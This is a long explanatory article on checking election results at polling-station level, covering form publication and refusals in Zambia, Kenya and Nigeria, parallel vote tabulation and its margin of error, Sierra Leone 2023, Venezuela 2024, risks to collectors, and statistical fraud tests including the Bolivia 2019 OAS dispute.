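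CCMG asked the commission to publish the totalling records for all 226 constituencies immediately, and images of the signed form, known in Zambia as the GEN 20, for every polling station. The first part of this request covers only 226 documents for the presidential election and another 226 for the constituency seats, which officials should already have completed. With these records, every party could have compared its agents' copies with the figures that went into the total.

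CCMG still found that Hichilema had won outright. But the exact figures matter because the presidential vote also determines how the parties share 40 reserved seats in parliament. A simple proportional split would give the UPND about 24 of those seats on the official figures and 22 on CCMG's.

### Closed courts and later reports

Anyone challenging the presidential result had seven days to file a petition. The courts closed on 24 August, and reports differ on whether the deadline was that day or the next. Human Rights Watch's *Zambia* (2026) says the authorities suspended judicial services until 28 August and so prevented legal challenges. Police called the closures an "intelligence-led and preventive measure" and gave no details.

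Linda Kasonde, a human rights lawyer, emailed a petition to the chief justice's personal address. By her account, summarised in allAfrica's *Zambia* (2026), he called the method "highly irregular" but said he would forward the documents to the Constitutional Court. The judiciary said that the documents had reached his private email and that nobody had formally filed them (Nkhata, *Chief justice speaks*, 2026). The government then went ahead with Hichilema's inauguration. In early October the Constitutional Court had not yet decided a separate case about whether the closure was lawful.

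No court is known to have ruled on the presidential figures by late November, but courts did hear disputes over parliamentary seats. In Mwandi, the UPND's candidate lost to an independent by 485 votes. She alleged bribery and accused the commission of breaking procedure when it counted and announced the results. The commission chose not to testify, and the High Court dismissed her petition for lack of proof, according to The Rio Times' *Zambia Court Upholds Lawmaker’s Win* (2026).

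The EU mission published its final report in early November. Its eight priority recommendations include transparency in tabulating results, according to The Brussels Times' *EU report flags Zambia's campaign inequalities, calls for urgent electoral reforms*. After Zambia's 2016 election, an earlier EU mission had more specifically recommended publishing the results from each polling station for all elections, as Lusaka Times reported. The commission had therefore known of the idea for most of a decade when it refused.

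Zambia's government called the new report flawed and said it had not had enough opportunity to contribute (Kunda, 2026, *EU polls report flawed*). It disputed findings about electoral reform and the country's democratic record, which leaves CCMG's comparison of station results without a detailed public answer.

### Kenya, 2022 and 2027

Kenya's commission took the opposite approach in August 2022. It posted images of Form 34A on a website as polling stations sent them in, and anyone could download them. Most of the roughly 46,000 forms were online within about a day, and the commission did not declare a winner until six days after the vote.

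Newsrooms typed in the figures from the images and broadcast running totals. For a time, different channels showed different candidates in the lead, largely because each newsroom was entering the forms in a different order. This worried viewers, but the differences between the totals shrank as the newsrooms entered more of the same forms.

The images proved more valuable after the declaration. Four of the seven commissioners disowned the result, and without published forms the public might have had to choose which group of officials to believe. Instead, Kenyans could use the forms to add up the votes themselves. The images were also among the copies that led the Supreme Court to reject the forms from Odinga's lawyers.

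The published images show only what the presiding officer wrote on each form, so they cannot reveal a miscount or a stuffed ballot box. The commission also released the images without a matching spreadsheet, so outsiders had to digitise the figures, as they did in Indonesia.

Kenya votes again in 2027. The election commission's chairperson, Erastus Ethekon, said in November 2026 that results at polling stations would remain final and that he was not planning a different results system, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). He asked "What more accountability are we asking for?" after promising that journalists, party agents and observers could watch the final verification at the national tallying centre.

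Publishing images of the forms online is one way to let people check the results, since a journalist in the national tallying centre can watch officials read out figures but cannot check 46,000 forms by eye. Ethekon did not promise in his reported remarks to put the images online again, although keeping the current system suggests that the commission will. The law requires their publication whatever he says, and civil society groups could usefully ask now for a date, a file format and a downloadable table.

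### Nigeria, 2023

Nigeria's election in February 2023 fell between these two cases. The Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) had promised that officials would photograph each polling unit's results form and upload the image to a public website on election day. Forms for the parliamentary contests began to appear as planned, but the presidential forms did not start to appear until late that night, and uploading continued for days. Some images were illegible.

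INEC declared Bola Tinubu the winner on 1 March while many forms were still missing. It blamed a technical fault, which it later described as a configuration error affecting the presidential contest. This is plausible, since results from the other contests uploaded normally, but the fault hit the contest that mattered most, and many opposition supporters did not believe the explanation.

Tinubu's opponents argued in court that INEC's failure to upload the forms, which it had publicly promised to do, invalidated the election. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in October 2023 and upheld his victory. Anyone relying on an authority's promise to publish should therefore try to get it into law, with a deadline, before the vote.

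BBC journalists added up the late forms from Rivers State and found that Peter Obi appeared to have won there, although the official result gave the state to Tinubu. The finding came months after the declaration, too late for anyone to base a petition on it.

### Reasons for refusal, and what to ask for instead

Election authorities sometimes withhold station-level results, as they did in Sierra Leone in 2023 and Venezuela in 2024. They may give several reasons or none. A requester should expect the common reasons and have a smaller request ready if the authority gives one of them.

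An authority may say that no law requires it to publish. This can be correct, and it is a good defence in court, as it was in Nigeria. But unless the law forbids publication, the authority can still choose to publish, and it can explain its decision. The requester can ask for documents that already exist, such as Zambia's 226 totalling records. A label can state that they are copies and that only the declared result is official, so that the authority does not seem to be announcing a second result.

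An election authority has a sound reason to delay publishing a station's results when publication would put staff in danger. A presiding officer may still be at the station with a hostile crowd outside, and the names and signatures on the form could expose officials to threats later. The authority can wait until staff have left, publish the figures first, and cover the names in the public image while letting party agents inspect the original. These measures take hours or days and would not justify withholding the figures permanently. Publication can also improve security, because there is less to gain from stealing or burning a form once thousands of people have a copy.

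A technical failure also justifies a delay if the authority describes it. If the website is down, the authority can give the files to parties, observers and newsrooms on a disk, or put them on an ordinary file-sharing service. It should also list the stations whose forms are missing, so outsiders can measure how complete the results are. In Zambia, a complete lack of data is an unlikely explanation, because the commission had a working plan to process results digitally and its staff were entering figures at the totalling centres.

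Partial results can confuse people while the count continues. Suppose candidate A wins 70% of the vote at 300 city stations and 40% at 700 rural stations of the same size. A loses with 49% overall. But if the city stations report first, A will have 58% when half the results are in, and supporters may later believe that somebody stole the election. In Zambia, the joint observer mission of the African Union and the regional bloc COMESA urged politicians to avoid premature declarations, according to allAfrica's *Zambia* (2026).

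Publishing station results without a running total would reduce confusion, as would stating how many stations are missing and where they are. If the authority still objects, a requester can agree to wait until the declaration, when there is no longer a partial total to misread and the concern about confusion is much weaker. The wait should be short where the deadline for petitions is only a week.

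Voters' privacy is the best reason for withholding a particular result. If four people vote at a station and all choose A, the form reveals how each of them voted. A unanimous result at a larger station also reveals every vote, but it is rare. The authority can combine a very small station with its neighbour in the published table, say which stations it has combined, and let agents check the separate forms in confidence. Outsiders then cannot match those few forms against the table, but this is a modest loss.

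This privacy concern cannot justify a refusal that covers a whole country. Zambia had an average of about 650 registered voters per station, of whom about 350 voted, based on CCMG's turnout estimate. Ballot counterfoils were a more serious threat to privacy there. The EU mission saw staff in most of the stations it visited write voters' card numbers on the counterfoils, which could allow somebody with both the ballot and its counterfoil to identify a vote. A request for station results should therefore ask for the results forms and the number of ballots issued, but not the ballots or counterfoils.

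## Collecting an independent set of results when the authority withholds its own

When an election authority won't release station-level results, outsiders can sometimes reconstruct them, because officials usually announce the count at each station and hand out or post copies of the results form. Party agents and volunteers can collect as many forms as possible and add up the votes. Observers can also estimate the national result from a random sample of stations, as CCMG did in Zambia with its parallel vote tabulation.

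Anyone can inspect a large collection of forms and, if the official station results are ever published, compare the two to find exactly which stations differ. But collecting the forms takes thousands of people, and forms from areas hostile to the collectors are the most likely to be missing. A sample needs far fewer observers and can produce an estimate within a day or two. It can show that a national total is wrong, but usually not where it went wrong.

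### How a parallel vote tabulation works

Before election day, the organizers draw a random sample of polling stations from the official list. They usually keep the sample secret so that nobody can arrange for just those stations to be run properly. Many also sample each district separately so that none is left out by chance.

They then train an observer for each station and rehearse the reporting. In Sierra Leone in 2023, National Election Watch (NEW), a coalition of civil society groups, deployed more than 6,000 observers and specially trained 750 of them for its sample. By 2 p.m. on election day, 98% of the sample observers had reported on how their stations opened (Conteh, 2023, *NEW Releases Situational Report on Election Day*). Early reports also help the organizers find out which observers they can't reach while there is still time to act.

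The observer stays through the count, copies down the figures the presiding officer announces, and sends them to a central office. Staff there check that the figures add up and call the observer about any that don't. If an observer can't get into a station, the organizers should record that station as missing. Sending the observer to a nearby station instead would bias the sample if people vote differently at stations that admit observers than at those that don't.

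The National Democratic Institute (NDI) has supported more than 170 parallel vote tabulations in over 50 countries. It stresses that the projections come from the results officials announce at the polling stations. A parallel vote tabulation therefore checks what happened between the station and the national total. Like published forms, it can't reveal a stuffed ballot box or a dishonest count at the station.

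The organizers should also set a rule for when to publish before they know the result. For example, they might require reports from 95% of the sample and wait for the authority's declaration. Otherwise they could publish a result they liked early and delay one they didn't. They should also say in advance how they will interpret a mismatch. According to Politico SL, NEW held that only the electoral commission could declare the outcome, but that a match with NEW's own projection would give it confidence that the official result reflected the ballots cast.

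### The margin of error

The simplest estimate of a candidate's support is the average of their shares at the sampled stations. Its margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is:

1.96 × (s/√n) × √(1 − n/N)

Here n is the number of stations in the sample, N is the number in the country, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the candidate's share varies between stations. The formula uses 1.96 because about 95% of random samples give an average within 1.96 standard errors of the true average. The last factor shrinks the margin as the sample approaches the whole country and becomes zero when observers cover every station.

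Suppose s is 0.20, the sample has 800 stations and the country has 12,000. Dividing 0.20 by the square root of 800 gives 0.0071, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0139. Multiplying by the last factor, 0.966, gives a margin of 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points. If candidate A averages 53% in the sample, the true average is probably between 51.7% and 54.3%.

The size of the country makes little difference to the margin. With 120,000 stations instead of 12,000, the same sample of 800 would have a margin of 1.4 points. A larger sample reduces the margin only slowly. In the country with 12,000 stations, it takes a sample of 3,200 to bring it down to 0.6 points. The variation between stations, s, matters a lot because doubling it doubles the margin, and it is large in countries where whole regions vote as blocs.

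In a race between two candidates, every point one loses goes to the other, so the margin of error on the lead is twice the margin on each share. A sample with a margin of 1.3 points on each share can't reliably identify the winner if the lead is less than about 2.7 points.

Averaging the shares also gives a station with 50 votes the same weight as one with 500. Suppose half the stations have 400 votes each and give A 40%, and the other half have 200 votes each and give A 60%. The average of the shares is 50%, but A has 46.7% of the votes. Dividing A's total votes in the sample by the total valid votes in the sample corrects this. The formula then needs a different s. Each station's difference from A's overall share is multiplied by the station's size relative to the average, and s is the standard deviation of the results. The margin of error hardly changes if the stations are of similar size,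 but it grows if the largest ones are also the most lopsided.

Missing reports widen the margin of error and can bias the estimate. Losing 40 of the 800 reports at random would only raise the margin from 1.3 to 1.4 points. But reports are rarely missing at random, since observers have the most trouble where roads are bad or where one party controls the area. If A's share is 20 points higher at the 40 missing stations than at the others, the estimate will be one point too low, and the margin of error will not account for this. The organizers should therefore publish the number and location of missing stations next to the margin.

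### Sierra Leone, June 2023

Sierra Leone's presidential election on 24 June 2023 was a good case for a sample, because the dispute was over a few percentage points. A candidate needs 55% of valid votes to avoid a run-off. Three days after the vote, the Electoral Commission for Sierra Leone's *Statement from the Chief Electoral Commissioner, Chairperson and National Returning Officer* (2023) declared that President Julius Maada Bio of the Sierra Leone People's Party (SLPP) had won with 56.17%, against 41.16% for Samura Kamara of the All People's Congress (APC).

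The commission had left out 120 polling stations because of tampering or violence, and said they could not materially affect the outcome. Its own figures support this. Bringing Bio below 55% would have taken about 59,000 more valid votes for other candidates, but 120 stations of average size have only about 34,000 registered voters.

NEW released its estimate the same day. *Close, contested but credible* (Adekaiyaoja, 2023), a paper for the Centre for Democracy and Development in West Africa, is the source of the figures below.

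| | NEW's estimate | Margin | Declared result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio | 50.4% | ±2.7 points | 56.17% |
| Kamara | 46.5% | ±2.7 points | 41.16% |
| Turnout | 77.3% | ±1.7 points | 83% |

The sample covered 6.1% of stations, or about 720. By the formula above, a margin of error of 2.7 points at that sample size implies that the standard deviation of Bio's share across stations was about 38 points. That is very high, but believable because the south and east vote heavily for the SLPP and the north and west for the APC.

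NEW's estimate also put Bio first, but even the top of its range, 53.1%, was below the threshold for avoiding a run-off. The declared figure was 5.8 points above the estimate, more than twice the margin of error. If that margin is at the 95% level, sampling error alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 samples. So either something was wrong with the sample, or the figures changed after officials announced them at the stations.

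NEW's record makes a bad sample less likely. In 2018 it used the same method and came within one percentage point of both leading candidates' results in both rounds. When critics claimed that the 2023 exercise fell short of NDI's standards, NDI replied that it was fully confident in the work. NDI had helped NEW carry out the exercise, so its endorsement carries limited weight. The EU observers, who had less at stake, called NEW's count "independent and credible" in their final report, according to The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *President Bio receives damning EU Election Observer Mission report*.

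The Carter Center, a US non-profit that has observed elections around the world, also found direct evidence of trouble at the tabulation centres. According to its final report, *General Elections in Sierra Leone* (2023), its observers saw open ballot boxes with cut seals at three of the five centres. In Freetown they could see the screens of only eight of the 40 data-entry computers, and staff at those eight sometimes had no forms to enter. The report also quotes the EU mission's finding that the first batch of results from Kailahun district had 153,668 votes from 407 stations. The mission called this mathematically improbable even if those were the district's largest stations.

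NEW's turnout estimate implies about 190,000 fewer ballots than the commission announced. The commission also reported that 0.39% of ballots were invalid, compared with an average of 5.7% in first rounds since 2007. Bio's opponents alleged that officials had credited invalid ballots to him, though Adekaiyaoja noted that the opponents offered no robust evidence.

If 5.7% of ballots were invalid in 2023 too, NEW's central estimates give Kamara about 1.14 million votes, very close to his official 1,148,262, and Bio about 1.24 million, against his official 1,566,932. One would expect this pattern if somebody had added votes for Bio and left Kamara's alone, which is what their theory would involve. This rough calculation depends on an assumed rate of invalid votes and ignores the margins of error, so it can't replace a comparison of the forms.

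The commission promised in its declaration to post the station results on its website. Two days later its chairperson, Mohamed Konneh, told Reuters that they would appear "in due course" but that this would take time (Daily Maverick, *Sierra Leone election observers flag statistical inconsistencies*, 2023). The EU Election Observation Mission asked for each station's results and copies of the forms, and the Carter Center (2023) suggested recounts where the commission's figures differed from those of agents or observers. By December the commission had published no station results, and the Carter Center doubted that publishing them could still resolve the discrepancies, because its observers had seen the broken seals.

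The government said that it could not interfere with an independent commission and that anyone unhappy with the result could go to court. The APC did not trust the courts and instead boycotted parliament and local councils. Its agents had been present at every count the Carter Center watched, so it should have had its own copies of many forms. Adekaiyaoja argued that the opposition needed to produce these copies to support its claims.

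In October 2023 the government and the APC signed an agreement after talks mediated by the African Union, the Commonwealth and the West African bloc ECOWAS. It set up a review of the electoral system led jointly by the two sides and the United Nations. The terms of reference, reproduced by the Tripartite Committee (2024), covered how officials collate, verify and publish results, and allowed the committee to request any relevant records. They also described the alleged irregularities as "yet to be substantiated". That was a little unfair to the critics, since the commission held the records that could have substantiated or refuted them.

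The two parties agreed to adopt 80 recommendations, and implementation was still under way more than two years after the election, according to Afrobarometer's *Sierra Leoneans urge political cooperation as trust in electoral commission falls*. The EU mission had separately recommended a downloadable database of station results for future elections, according to journalist Mabinty Kamara's *EU renews calls for detailed election results in Sierra Leone*. The Carter Center wanted the law to require publication.

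### Venezuela, July 2024

In Venezuela the opposition set out to collect every form, and the voting system made this easier than in most countries. Voters choose on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a paper receipt that they put in a box. When voting ends, polling staff and party agents sign on the screen. The machine then prints the form, called the *acta*, and sends the result to the National Electoral Council (CNE). Party agents are entitled to a copy of the *acta*. At more than half of the machines, officials then count the paper receipts in public to check the electronic result.

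The election on 28 July 2024 had 30,026 voting tables in 15,797 centres. President Nicolás Maduro's main opponent was Edmundo González, who ran after the authorities had blocked the opposition's first choice, María Corina Machado. Shortly after midnight, the CNE announced that Maduro had won by 51.2% to 44.2%, based on about 80% of the results.

The CNE usually publishes the result from each table on its website. This time it said a cyberattack had made that impossible. The Carter Center's final report, *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela*, gives several reasons to doubt this explanation. The CNE first said the attack had delayed the transmission of results, although it had previously described the transmission network as completely isolated from the internet. It later said it had meant an attack on its web server. Even if that was true, the CNE could have given the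 parties the results on a disk. It also cancelled three post-election audits, including one that would have compared the results stored on a sample of machines with the central figures, the original forms and the paper receipts.

The Carter Center had come to Venezuela at the CNE's invitation, with a written agreement that it could observe freely. On 29 July the Center called for the immediate publication of results from each polling station, which it described as critical to its assessment. The next day it withdrew its 17-member mission because of the security situation and the CNE's refusal to publish the results. It said that day that it could not verify the declared result and that the election could not be considered democratic. On 2 August the CNE raised Maduro's share to 51.9%, again without any breakdown.

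Machado initially cited four quick counts (another name for parallel vote tabulations) that put González at about 70%. The forms were evidence the public could check. At several polling stations, according to Caracas Chronicles, officials and soldiers stopped the machines from printing forms or took the forms away. A new CNE rule also required party agents to be registered to vote at the station where they served, which made it harder for the opposition to place agents at new centres in Maduro's strongholds. Even so, Machado said the opposition had 40% of the forms by 1 a.m. By 1 August it had published photographs of about 24,500 forms, or 81.7%, along with a file of the figures.

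| | González | Maduro |
|---|---|---|
| CNE announcement, 2 August | 43.1% | 51.9% |
| Forms published by the opposition | 67.1% | 30.4% |
| The same forms, plus a vote for Maduro from every registered voter at the missing tables | 50.2% | 47.8% |

The last row is the Carter Center's worst case for González. He led by 3,915,001 votes on the published forms. The tables with missing forms had 3,576,544 registered voters, so he would still have won if every one of them had voted for Maduro. The missing forms were unevenly spread, with about a third missing in Caracas and the state of Carabobo, compared with only 3% in Táchira. But the worst case gives Maduro all the votes from the missing forms, so González's lead would survive even if the opposition's forms came mainly from friendly areas, as some objected. The margin of error for a random sample would be meaningless here, because the published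 forms weren't chosen at random.

The proof only just worked. The forms covered tables with 83% of the registered voters in the data, and with the same lead and turnout, the worst-case proof would have failed below about 82%. In an election with 60% turnout and a five-point lead, the collectors would need forms from tables with about 97% of registered voters. Few opposition parties could collect that many, so in a close race most would have to make some assumption about the missing tables.

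### Were the Venezuelan forms genuine?

The totals are reliable only if the forms are genuine. Each genuine form is printed on the CNE's security paper and carries the signatures of polling staff and party agents, a hash computed from the vote record on the machine, a digital signature, and a QR code containing the results. The Carter Center found the required security features on the original forms it examined and on the online images. The photographs also varied in quality and technical details, as expected if thousands of people used their own phones.

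To check the typed figures, the Carter Center compared 100 randomly chosen tables with the photographs and found no discrepancies. This implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of the entries contained errors. A Venezuelan fact-checking organization compared the forms with photographs and videos of local results posted on social media and found them consistent. Academic experts also judged the forms authentic.

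In October 2024 Jennie Lincoln, who had led the Carter Center's mission, showed original tally sheets to the Organization of American States. The sheets had arrived by international mail, and she did not say who sent them, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2024). The undisclosed sender weakens the chain of custody, but the marks on the sheets are evidence regardless of their source. The most decisive test would be to compare the sheets' hashes with the vote records on the machines, which the authorities held.

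Maduro's government said the forms were forged but offered no evidence, and it opened an investigation into opposition figures, including González. The ruling party's agents were entitled to copies from the same machines, so the party could have published forms that contradicted the opposition's. Neither the party nor the CNE ever did. This is probably the strongest evidence against the forgery claim, because a few hundred conflicting forms would have seriously damaged the opposition's case.

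Maduro also asked the Supreme Court to verify the result. On 22 August, the court said it had examined the electoral material and confirmed his victory. No opposition or independent observers were present, and the court did not publish its method or evidence. The CNE's continued failure to publish is even harder to explain given that it could supply material to the court.

When the Carter Center published its final report in 2025, the CNE had still not released results by table. The report concluded that the forms showed a clear victory for González. It also noted that the Center had visited only a limited number of polling stations, so its verdict on the result rests mainly on the forms rather than on what its observers saw.

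### Counts by candidates and by non-partisan groups

One side in the election collected the Venezuelan forms, while NEW's sample was non-partisan. A party has a motive to discard unfavourable forms or to announce a total before it has enough of them. In Sierra Leone, the SLPP said that tallies from its own party centres showed there would be no run-off, while Kamara told his supporters he was heading for an "overwhelming victory", as allAfrica reported. The two claims could not both be true. Mundubile's claim of victory in Zambia also conflicted with CCMG's estimate.

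A party can largely overcome this suspicion by publishing every form it has, listing the ones it lacks, and assuming that its opponent won all the votes that might be missing. The Venezuelan opposition published its forms, and the Carter Center did this worst-case calculation. As long as the forms are genuine, nobody then has to trust the party's honesty. A total that a party announces without the forms deserves very little weight.

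A non-partisan group starts with more credibility because it has no candidate and a random draw decides which stations it will report. GNDEM (2023), an international network of domestic election monitors, defended NEW's methods on the basis of shared principles for impartial observation, though NEW is one of its members. Outsiders still have to trust that the group drew the sample at random and reported every station in it. The group can reduce the need for trust by giving a third party a sealed list of the sampled stations before the vote and publishing the station data afterwards. NEW promised to publish its data, according to Forum News' *NEW Discredits ECSL* (2023).

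If a party's forms match the observers' reports at the sampled stations, that is evidence that the rest of its forms are genuine.

### The danger to collectors

People who collect results independently can be arrested. In Zimbabwe in August 2023, police arrested 41 local monitors late on election night, most of whom worked for pro-democracy organizations, and seized their computers and phones. The police alleged that the equipment was "used to unlawfully tabulate" results from polling stations and called the work "subversive and criminal", TRT World reported. The monitors' lawyer told the court that officers armed with AK-47 rifles had carried out the raid. The magistrate set bail at $200.

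NEW's leaders received death threats after they published their estimate, and several had to leave the country. In Venezuela, Machado went into hiding and González fled to Spain. The rights group Foro Penal had counted more than 1,500 arrests by 20 August, but these were part of a wider crackdown that was not limited to people who had collected forms.

Organizers can reduce some of these risks. Before the vote, they can get legal advice on whether the law distinguishes between estimating a result and declaring one, and state publicly that they will only estimate it. They can also have observers send each report to at least two places, one of them abroad, so that a raid on one office doesn't destroy the count. In Venezuela, tens of thousands of people held the forms between them, which made the forms much harder to seize.

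Collectors can also cover names and signatures in the images they publish, as an election authority might. This removes one mark of authenticity, but the paper, hash, digital signature and QR code remain.

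## Testing station-level results once they are in hand

A checker who has the station results should start with the tests that need the fewest assumptions, such as comparing a form with a published figure or adding up a column. Anyone who does these should get the same answer. A statistical test needs a theory of how people vote when nobody cheats, and the theory may be wrong.

### Matching, adding and comparing

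The first task is to compare the results with the list of polling stations that the authority published before the vote. A missing station leaves some doubt about the result of every later test. A station that appears twice, or was never on the list, adds votes that don't belong in the total.

The checker then compares each published figure with the image of the signed form. If there are too many forms to read, the checker can use a random sample to test whether changes to the typed figures could have decided the election. Suppose A leads by 100,000 votes across 10,000 stations, and nobody could have moved more than 200 votes from B to A at one station without making the result there look absurd. Each vote moved changes the lead by two, so creating that lead would have required altering the figures for at least 250 stations, or 2.5% of them. The chance that a random sample of 120 forms would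 miss all of the altered stations is 0.975 to the power of 120, or about 5%.

The next step is to check the arithmetic within each form. Officials often fill in forms late at night and make honest mistakes, so the direction of the errors matters more than their number. Honest errors should help two evenly matched candidates about equally often. The probability that at least 40 out of 50 such errors would favour candidate A by chance is about one in 84,000.

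The checker can then add up the station results in each constituency, and then the constituency totals, to see where any difference from the declared total arises. In *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, Lindeman and Stark (2012) make a similar check the first phase of one kind of ballot audit. The audit can't proceed if the subtotals don't add up to the declared totals.

All these tests would miss a form that somebody rewrote before publication if the arithmetic still added up. Independently held copies can reveal the change, as observers' reports did in Zambia. A single conflicting copy shows only that either it or the official form is wrong, and in Kenya in 2022 the challengers' copies were the unreliable ones. But if agents of two rival parties hold matching copies that differ from the official form, the official form is probably false. Security marks like those on Venezuela's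 forms can also help show which version is genuine.

### Turnout and the winner's share

Statistical tests are most useful for choosing which stations to examine first, or when there are no independent copies of the results. One of the best-known tests checks for ballot stuffing, which raises both turnout and the winner's share. For example, suppose a station has 1,000 registered voters, and 500 of them vote, 250 for A. If somebody adds 200 ballots for A, turnout rises from 50% to 70%, and A's share rises from 50% to 64%.

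Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012), in *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, plotted turnout against the winner's share for local results from 11 countries. In most countries, the results clustered around a typical turnout and share. In Russia and Uganda, the cluster stretched towards high turnout and high support for the winner, and a second cluster appeared close to 100% on both.

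The researchers simulated each election to estimate how much fraud would produce these shapes. They drew turnout and support in each district from bell curves fitted to the real data, then added "incremental" fraud, in which the winner gains some ballots from non-voters and opponents, and "extreme" fraud, in which the winner gets almost all of them. They tried every combination of the two fraud rates in steps of one percentage point and kept the one that best matched the real results.

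For Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, the best match had incremental fraud in 64% of districts and extreme fraud in 3.3%. Uganda's figures were 49% and 1.1%. Both rates were zero or almost zero in the other countries.

The simulation assumes that in a clean election, turnout and support each follow a bell curve and are independent of each other. Neither has to be true. If A is popular in rural areas and rural people vote more, honest results will also stretch towards the top right of the plot. Canada's results formed two clusters because Quebec votes differently from English-speaking Canada. Finland's cluster stretched in two directions, apparently because a controversial party had mobilised voters.

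Klimek and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may affect the estimate of incremental fraud, but say the differences cannot explain extreme fraud. This seems right for Russia, where roughly 3,000 districts with more than two million voters between them reported near-total turnout and 100% support for the ruling party. A few villages might vote unanimously, but 3,000 such districts are hard to explain without fraud. The 64% figure is much less reliable because it depends on the bell curves.

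Researchers have since used the test on Turkey. *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* (2017) found a pattern "compatible with" ballot stuffing, though weaker than Russia's. *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* (2023) found no statistically significant sign of stuffing. A negative result doesn't rule out fraud, because moving votes between candidates leaves turnout unchanged.

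The best way to check such tests is to use them on elections where there is other evidence of what happened. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) did this for municipal elections with recorded evidence of fraud, or of its absence, at every polling station. The statistics and the recordings largely agreed, although it could take several tests to expose fraud that somebody had tried to disguise. The study also analysed observers' records of the order in which officials counted the ballots. This order can help reveal fraud because ballots stuffed into a box in a bundle may come out together, producing an unusually long run of votes for one candidate.

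### Digit tests

Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of numbers. The expected share of numbers starting with d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. A related test uses the second digit, which should be 0 about 12% of the time and 9 about 8.5%. Both tests are based on the idea that invented or altered vote counts will not follow these frequencies.

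Benford's first-digit law works best for numbers that range from tens to many thousands, but polling stations are often too similar in size to produce that range. If every station has about 500 voters and candidate A wins between 40% and 60% at each, A's counts will run from about 200 to 300. Nearly all of them will start with 2, so the election will fail the test even without fraud. Atlas Obscura raised this objection to using the law on polling station results.

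In *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011) compared elections that were full of fraud with others that probably had none worth measuring, and also used simulated elections. Agreement with Benford's law followed no pattern in either group, and they called the law's success rate as a test for fraud "essentially equivalent to a toss of a coin".

In *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, Walter Mebane, a political scientist who works on the second-digit test, argued that the critics had simulated elections unlike any real one and had applied the test to the wrong level of results. He thought the expected frequencies should allow for ordinary features of elections, such as tactical voting. But he agreed that whether the tests could detect fraud was still an open question. A checker therefore shouldn't accuse anyone of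 fraud because results fail a Benford test, or assume the results are sound because they pass.

Other tests use the last digit. Someone who invents results may prefer round numbers, which would produce too many final zeros. These tests assume that the last digit of an honest count is close to random, which is reasonable for counts in the hundreds. They don't work for a small party that gets only a few votes at each station, since the last digit is then the whole count and low digits will be much more common. Officials who round their figures out of laziness would also produce too many zeros. *What the Numbers Say* proposes its own digit test as a complement to other methods.

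### Changes in late-counted votes

Losing candidates often cite the disappearance of an early lead as evidence of fraud. Their argument assumes that late-counted votes should resemble early ones. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, call this the "early-count mirage" and give many innocent reasons for a shift.

In Pennsylvania in 2020, officials could not start processing postal ballots until election day. These ballots leaned Democratic, and Joe Biden took the lead 61 hours after polls closed. In Peru's 2021 run-off, the count shifted toward the left-wing candidate as rural results arrived, then slightly back toward the right-wing candidate at the end, because embassy votes came last, by diplomatic pouch.

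Mistakes in the analysis can make an ordinary change look impossible. A lawsuit about Pennsylvania put the chance of the state's late swing at one in a quadrillion. The calculation assumed Biden should have won the same number of votes from the late ballots as from the early ones, although fewer than 10% of the ballots were late.

### Bolivia, 2019

Bolivia's presidential election on 20 October 2019 shows how much damage a mistaken test can do. President Evo Morales needed a ten-point lead over Carlos Mesa to avoid a run-off. At 7.50 p.m. the election authority announced that he was 7.87 points ahead, with about 83% of voting tables counted. It then stopped publishing updates for almost 24 hours. When it resumed, his lead was 10.15 points, and the final figure was 10.57.

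The Organization of American States (OAS), which had observed the election, expressed concern the next day and then audited the results. Its preliminary report, on 10 November, described a highly unlikely trend in the last 5% of the count. Morales agreed to new elections that afternoon, but within hours the heads of the military and police asked him to resign, and he fled to Mexico. In its final report in December, the OAS cited "a massive and unexplainable surge in the final 5% of the vote count" and argued that Morales would not have reached a ten-point lead without it.

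Idrobo and colleagues tested this claim with the results and reporting times of Bolivia's 34,555 forms. They first explained why late votes would favour Morales anyway. Bolivia picks each table's poll workers by lot from the voters registered there. Less educated voters were more likely to support Morales, and the researchers expected voting and counting to take slightly longer at tables in these voters' areas.

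Even a small delay mattered, because 97% of tables sent their results between 4.30 and 9 p.m. At the busiest time, ten minutes could move a table from the 36th to the 46th percentile in the reporting order. Morales's average lead rose from almost nothing at the earliest tables to about 40 points at the latest. Adjusting for education, region and how rural the area was made the rise much smaller. The trend is therefore unsurprising, though this doesn't prove that education caused the delays.

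The OAS had made the more specific claim that Morales's share jumped suddenly once officials had verified 95% of the vote. It drew a smoothed line on each side of that point by averaging nearby tables. This method is inaccurate at the end of a line, where there are neighbours on only one side. Suppose Morales's share rises steadily by one point with each 1% of the count. The average of the tables between 91% and 95% will be two points below his true share at 95%, and the average of those between 95% and 99% will be two points above it, so the graph will show a false four-point jump.

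Idrobo and colleagues fitted a sloping line on each side instead, and the visible jump disappeared. Their formal test estimated a jump of 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 7.3 points. If the central estimate applied to the whole of the last 5%, it would have added at most about 0.3 points to a lead that exceeded the threshold by 0.57 points. The test leaves no good statistical evidence of a decisive jump, though it doesn't rule one out, because a jump at the upper end of the interval could have been just large enough to lift the lead over the threshold.

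The OAS had also found a "striking upward trend" in Bolivia's slower official count, which used separate timestamps. After seeing an early draft of the critics' paper, the OAS posted its data and code. Another researcher, David Rosnick, then discovered that the OAS had sorted the times alphabetically, so that 7.01 p.m. came right after 7.01 a.m. The trend disappeared once the times were in chronological order.

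Posting the files was the most useful part of the OAS's response, because it let outsiders find the second error. The OAS does not appear to have withdrawn the claim. Its statistical analyst, Nooruddin, published further work in 2020. CEPR (2020), a Washington think tank and persistent critic of the OAS, said this work essentially repeated the audit's mistaken findings.

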